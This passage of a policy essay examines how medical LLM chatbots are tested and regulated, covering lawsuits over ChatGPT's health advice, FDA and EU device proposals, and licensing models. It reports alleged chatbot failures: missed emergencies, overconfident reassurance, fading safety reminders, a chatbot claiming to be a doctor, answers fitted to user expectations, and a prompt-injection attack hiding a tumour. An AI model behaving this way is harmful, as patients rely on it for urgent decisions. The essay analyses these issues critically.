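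Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), also in *Nature Medicine*, ran a newer test on ChatGPT Health itself. They used 60 cases that clinicians had written across 21 areas of medicine, and varied each in 16 ways to obtain 960 responses. According to the Tech Justice Law complaint, the product missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The plaintiff's lawyers had an incentive to cite an unfavourable study, and the cases were invented. But the failures weren't caused by users forgetting to mention a symptom, because the researchers supplied the descriptions. OpenAI's disclaimer would do little to help a user with one of these emergencies, since people consult chatbots about decisions like whether to go to hospital.

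The most favourable result comes from a study in *The Lancet* in which patients talked to a diagnostic AI chatbot before an urgent primary care appointment. None of almost 100 conversations had to be stopped for safety reasons, according to *KI-Dialog vor Hausarzttermin zeigte in Praxisstudie kaum Sicherheitsprobleme* (2026), a report in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, the German medical association's journal. With so few conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also about to see a clinician who could correct a wrong suggestion. The study therefore supports using a specific tool within a clinic's care more than it supports consulting a chatbot alone.

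Marvin Kopka, a psychologist and medical informatics researcher at TU Berlin, has tested several versions of ChatGPT for accuracy and consistency on health questions. In *Studie* (2026), an interview published by the German health insurer AOK, he said that he trusts AI answers in principle, but with limits. He thinks AI can answer simple questions well, such as one about a photograph of a change in the skin.

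The strongest practical objection to regulation is that many users have no doctor to ask. OpenAI's executives raised unequal access to care when they presented the wider release in July 2026, and Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, also notes that people turn to chatbots because they lack access to doctors. For them, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be much better than nothing, and a rule that made it refuse every medical question would itself cause harm.

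The objection is weaker where a chatbot keeps people away from care they could have had. Hansen cites a survey in which one in three people said they would skip or delay care on the advice of AI. Winters had access to care but lost confidence in it after seeing several doctors who, he felt, largely dismissed his symptoms. He then relied on ChatGPT. Users without a doctor also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because nobody else will catch it. Their situation is a good reason to keep chatbots available and to test them first on whether they recognise emergencies, but it does not show that a disclaimer is enough protection.

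### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

Regulators have held back, but private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in California. Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, filed suit in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. A similar suit came two months earlier, although The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* called Winters's case the first of its kind.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. He says it wrote him a recovery plan and advised him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement during weeks of dizzy spells. On 13 July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. Hours earlier, he alleges, ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility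 had probably caused the embolism.

In October 2024, when Winters asked ChatGPT about numbness in his thigh, the reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer. If that is correct, the warnings were rarest for the user who relied on ChatGPT most. A regulator could reasonably give less weight to a disclaimer on a website if the warning disappears from the advice itself.

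Three other suits make related allegations:

- In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. OpenAI replied that the exchanges took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
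- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and gave him instructions on doses before a mental health crisis put him in hospital, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported in October.
- The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero before her death. No court had tested the claim that this contributed to her death when EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) appeared the next day.

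All four plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence or giving unlicensed medical advice. Winters relies on two provisions of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 2052 prohibits practising medicine without a physician's certificate, and section 4999.9 prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing the care. He argues that a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which would require OpenAI to prove that it took due care.

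A licensing claim avoids the question of intended purpose, because the court looks at what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person. OpenAI's description of the product is at most part of its defence. Winters could not have brought a device-law claim himself, because only the federal government can enforce the device statute. But licensing law has its own difficulties. Legislators wrote section 2052 for people, so Winters's lawyers argue partly by analogy that an unlicensed person who ran a business the way OpenAI does would be in breach. Section 4999.9 fits better when a chatbot claims to be a doctor, as Character.AI's "Emilie" allegedly did. In Winters's case, the lawyers argue that ChatGPT implied it had a licence through its confident tone and its use of his medical history.

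The two kinds of law would also lead to different products. Winters wants the court to order that ChatGPT always refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and automatically end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Under device law, a chatbot may diagnose once its maker has shown that it does so safely enough. Only humans can get a medical licence, so if courts accepted that ChatGPT's answers amount to practising medicine, better evidence of safety alone would not make them lawful. That could be worse than device regulation for people who have no doctor.

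## The remedies proposed and what regulators have done

Device law can do more for patients than a licensing ban only if the maker of a safe product can realistically get it approved. In their January 2025 paper, Freyer and colleagues look for a "middle ground" between developers who find the current rules too slow and critics who see no place for LLMs in medical decisions. They propose removing clearly unsafe products and making changes that would let responsible makers gain approval.

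### What the middle ground asks of makers and regulators

The paper lists 27 recommendations. Seven come from principles for machine learning in medical devices that American, Canadian and British regulators wrote before they had LLMs in mind. Many of the 27 are ordinary good practice, such as securing the software against attack.

The most important demand is that makers state what their product is for and what it cannot do, and limit its output to that purpose with technical measures that check each answer. A tool for explaining blood pressure readings, for example, would not give an opinion on a rash. Such checks are stronger than written instructions to the model, which Weissman and colleagues found LLMs often failed to follow. They also give regulators a product with defined limits to examine.

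The chatbot's purpose would determine how it is tested. Its maker would use benchmarks designed for the task, with cases that were not in the model's training data, since a model may reproduce answers it has already seen. Any clinical trials should be prospective and blinded. Freyer and colleagues also want the user and the software tested together. This matters a great deal for laypeople, who did far worse with chatbots in Bean's experiment than the same models did alone.

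The recommendation on human oversight calls for health professionals to make decisions informed by the software. This is workable in a clinic but poorly suited to an app for the public, because someone who consults a symptom checker at home has no professional to make the final decision. Freyer and colleagues do not explain who would take that role, so their framework offers a much clearer route to makers of professional tools than to makers of tools for patients.

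Three further recommendations are for regulators. The first is a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test a product under lighter rules while the regulator adjusts its guidance based on the results. The second is a voluntary alternative pathway, which would let a maker choose between the standard route, such as a 510(k) submission, and one with more flexible requirements for new kinds of device. Several regulators have proposed such pathways, and Britain's MHRA has piloted one. The third is enforcement discretion for products with little or no risk. The alternative pathway is the most useful of the three for an LLM that gives medical advice, because a sandbox covers only a trial period and such a product is rarely low-risk enough for enforcement discretion.

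### Prof. Valmed and the claim that approval is impossible

Within three months of the paper, a German LLM product gained approval under current law, disproving the claim that such products could not. VDE, a German technology association, reports in *Medical co-pilot* (2025) that a notified body certified Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool that helps medical professionals diagnose patients and choose treatments, as a class IIb device. VDE calls it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to receive such a certificate. The class also includes ventilators and infusion pumps, according to heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

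Like the product that Freyer and colleagues describe, Prof. Valmed has a defined group of users, searches a database of validated medical sources, and shows references with its answers. VDE's health unit planned the approval process for the maker from the start, and a testing centre that VDE founded with the state of Hesse developed the software. VDE therefore has an interest in presenting the certificate as a success, and its announcement gives no accuracy figures. But an independent body issued the certificate, so the legal point does not depend on VDE's judgement of the product.

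The certificate has little bearing on tools for laypeople. A doctor can open the cited guideline, notice that the answer has left out pulmonary embolism, and ask again. A passenger with chest pain after a long flight may not know that embolism is possible, and may not mention the detail that would point to it. The maker of a public symptom checker would have to show that its product works despite both problems, and the product might fall into class III because a wrong answer could be fatal.

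The evidence from the United States is less clear. The FDA cleared UpDoc's LLM software for patients in December 2025, yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. A possible explanation comes from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. If that is right, the LLM talks to the patient while fixed rules determine the care, and the clearance sets no precedent for a model that reaches its own medical conclusions.

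### Enforcement and discretion together

In July 2025 Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert turned to AI agents in a *Nature Medicine* paper. An agent in their sense is a system in which an LLM controls other tools, such as image analysis, note-taking and patient databases, and carries out a complex workflow by itself. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarises their proposals by how soon regulators could adopt them:

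- **Immediately:** regulators extend enforcement discretion to more products, or classify some systems with a medical purpose as something other than medical devices.
- **In the medium term:** voluntary alternative pathways replace a single check before sale with continuing oversight, based on data from real use. A maker guilty of misconduct could lose access and have to use the standard route.
- **In the long term:** agents qualify somewhat as doctors do, and gain autonomy only after they have performed safely under training.

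The group had become less hopeful about sandboxes, which it now thought would take too much of regulators' time and resources to be widely used. It considered alternative and adaptive pathways the most realistic remedy, and thought agents would probably remain impossible to implement in any meaningful way in the medium term without substantial reform.

The 2024 demand for enforcement and the 2025 demand for wider discretion are compatible if discretion is public, has conditions and covers products whose makers can show that they manage the risks. An authority that announces which requirements it will waive, and for whom, can more easily act against everyone else and can withdraw the concession if something goes wrong.

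The January paper, however, proposed discretion for products with little or no risk, and an agent that runs a clinical workflow without supervision is hardly low-risk. The other immediate option, classifying such systems as non-devices, fits the group's earlier position worse because it would remove the device-law powers that the group wants authorities to use. In Europe, the MDR also obliges authorities to act when a maker does not correct a breach, so a broad American-style policy of discretion would probably require new EU legislation.

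The FDA is already trying something close to the group's compromise. In a pilot called TEMPO, companies are exempt from needing authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. People who seek therapy may be vulnerable, so the pilot is a real test of whether monitoring can make up for the missing review. Unlike in the case of Health Tracker, the FDA knows who the participants are and what they offer.

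### Protecting chatbot users and hospital patients

The Dresden researchers have also proposed safeguards for products that no approval route covers. In a December 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Falk Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert discussed AI characters, chatbots with a human-like personality to which some users become strongly attached. TU Dresden's *Researchers call for clear regulations on AI tools* (2025) describes their main proposal, a "Guardian Angel" AI that would be independent of the chatbot and connected to applications that remember earlier conversations. If it detected a dangerous pattern, it would warn the user or point to sources of help. The researchers also want age verification and a mandatory risk assessment before release, because they think the AI Act's requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI is not enough.

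A second system can detect what the first misses, particularly if a different company runs it and has no interest in keeping the user engaged. But the Guardian Angel would have to read intimate conversations continuously and be accurate enough to recognise a crisis without constant false alarms. If its maker intended it to monitor users for signs of mental illness, it could itself be a medical device, so the proposal would add to device regulation and could not replace it.

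Ostermann and colleagues propose simpler measures in their companion article on therapy-like chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot should state that it is not an approved mental health tool, refrain from impersonating therapists, keep to basic non-medical information, and direct users to professional support when they need it. Anyone could check this behaviour with open-access tests. Developers could adopt these measures without waiting for a regulator to decide whether their chatbot is a medical device.

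In 2026 Jan Clusmann and colleagues, including Freyer, Wiest, Gilbert and Kather, extended the work to hospitals in a review in *Nature*. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, they distinguish risks from attackers, from the model and from how clinicians use it. An attacker might hide instructions in a prompt that cause a model to miss a visible tumour in a tissue sample. A model may fit its answers too closely to what a user expects. A clinician may trust a confident answer too readily. The review also reports "shadow use", in which staff consult LLMs informally and without safeguards.

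Clusmann and colleagues recommend local teams to oversee AI in clinical practice and central security centres to detect incidents across several institutions. Together, they could detect a fault that no single hospital would recognise as part of a pattern. Patients who use a chatbot at home would benefit much less, because no local team monitors their conversations.

### The FDA's discussion paper

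On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with its fullest thinking so far on such products. The agency states that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not settle whether the ideas fit existing legal powers. The paper covers many of the same topics as the Dresden proposals and, according to Innolitics, cites the Dresden group's paper on agents.

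The FDA begins by assessing risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four steps: information that does not direct the user, advice to take a particular action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain requires emergency care ranks high. MedTech Dive reports a similar contrast for autonomous software, between prescribing antibiotics for strep throat and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

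This scheme deals sensibly with disclaimers. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and reviewers would consider how a conversation might realistically move from giving information to giving instructions. Health Tracker's jet lag reply would rank high on the consequences axis even though it included a reminder to consult a doctor or pharmacist about medication.

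For review before sale, the FDA is considering what it calls competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors are examined. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency considers conventional testing unsuitable because an LLM has too many possible inputs and outputs. A maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, as configured for users. These would test, for instance, whether it recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, stays within its scope and answers reworded questions consistently. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

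Clinical confirmation would follow. Depending on the risk, a maker might test the software on past patient data, run it in the background without showing clinicians the results, test it with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers, or conduct a prospective study. For a chatbot aimed at the public, tests with actors would be more informative than benchmarks alone because they can reveal what the software fails to ask. But actors know their script, so they may not leave out the same information that real users do.

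The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals and have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Such a review could catch the jet lag reply even if the user never reported any harm. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, arguing that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and test only one version of a model. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Early users would be exposed to any fault until monitoring found it, so the case for the exchange is weakest where a single wrong answer could be fatal.

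Under another proposal, an AI model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Other companies that build medical devices on the model could then refer to the file with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The file could ease the problem of models changing without warning, but the FDA itself asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

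The largest gap in the FDA's discussion paper is which functions count as devices. The agency acknowledges that some uses of generative AI in health care may lie outside its oversight but does not identify them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm adds that the agency has not explained how the risk grid relates to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The discussion paper is of some use to companies that want approval, but it does not change the position of those that sell an unapproved "AI Doctor" or insist that their chatbots only provide information.

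### More than 500 comments

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. It prefers tests of specific tasks to any broad finding of "competency", a position close to the Dresden group's view of benchmarks.

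The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but the FDA suggested a higher ranking because patients often cannot check an answer, and that concern applies fully to anyone who uses a symptom checker alone.

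Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, an advocacy nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous health uses of generative AI. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and a backlash against them. His forecast is close to the Dresden group's, though UpDoc, like other makers of cleared products, would benefit from firmer rules.

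The disagreement predates the discussion paper. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Formal policy may still be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. If generative AI follows the same course, the framework supposed to give regulators the confidence to enforce the law could arrive near the end of the decade.

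### Revising the MDR

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must agree to it. Among other changes, the revision would rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could fall into class I, and reduce the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A lower risk class would let the maker of a modest tool declare conformity without paying a notified body. It would also make enforcement more important, because national authorities would have to find the makers whose declarations were wrong. The change should matter less for a chatbot that assesses chest pain, since the severity of the possible harm would still put it in a higher class.

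### Licensing AI or keeping the device rules

David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel proposed a more radical alternative in *NEJM AI* in 2024. They would treat clinical LLMs as a form of intelligence and train and test them much like clinicians. In January 2025 Freyer and colleagues called the idea "highly speculative" and incompatible with the narrow concept of a device in current law. They also objected that it blurs the difference between a model and the application built on it, which has many features that regulators already know how to assess. Six months later a similar scheme was the long-term option in the group's own paper on agents, and by August 2026 it had influenced the FDA.

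Licensing is attractive because the bodies that license doctors face the same problem as device regulators. They cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will ever see, so they examine a range of skills, supervise early practice and keep the power to withdraw the licence. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter consider this model particularly important for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision. They accept that it would require new federal capabilities and action by Congress.

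The analogy between licensing doctors and licensing LLMs has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles hard cases will manage easy ones, and that the doctor will be much the same a month after the exam. These assumptions are unsafe for an LLM, which may fail when a user rephrases a question and may change whenever its developer updates it. A licensing body would have to examine the finished product repeatedly, and much of that work would resemble the device testing that licensing was meant to replace.

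Researchers at Oxford have instead proposed working within the existing MDR. This avoids the wait for a new institution and keeps the duties that already apply to makers, including a stated purpose, clinical evidence and risk management. Prof. Valmed is evidence that this can work for a tool that answers professionals from a fixed collection of sources. The approach suits agents and general-purpose chatbots less well, because their makers would have to narrow them considerably before they could describe every medical function as the MDR requires.
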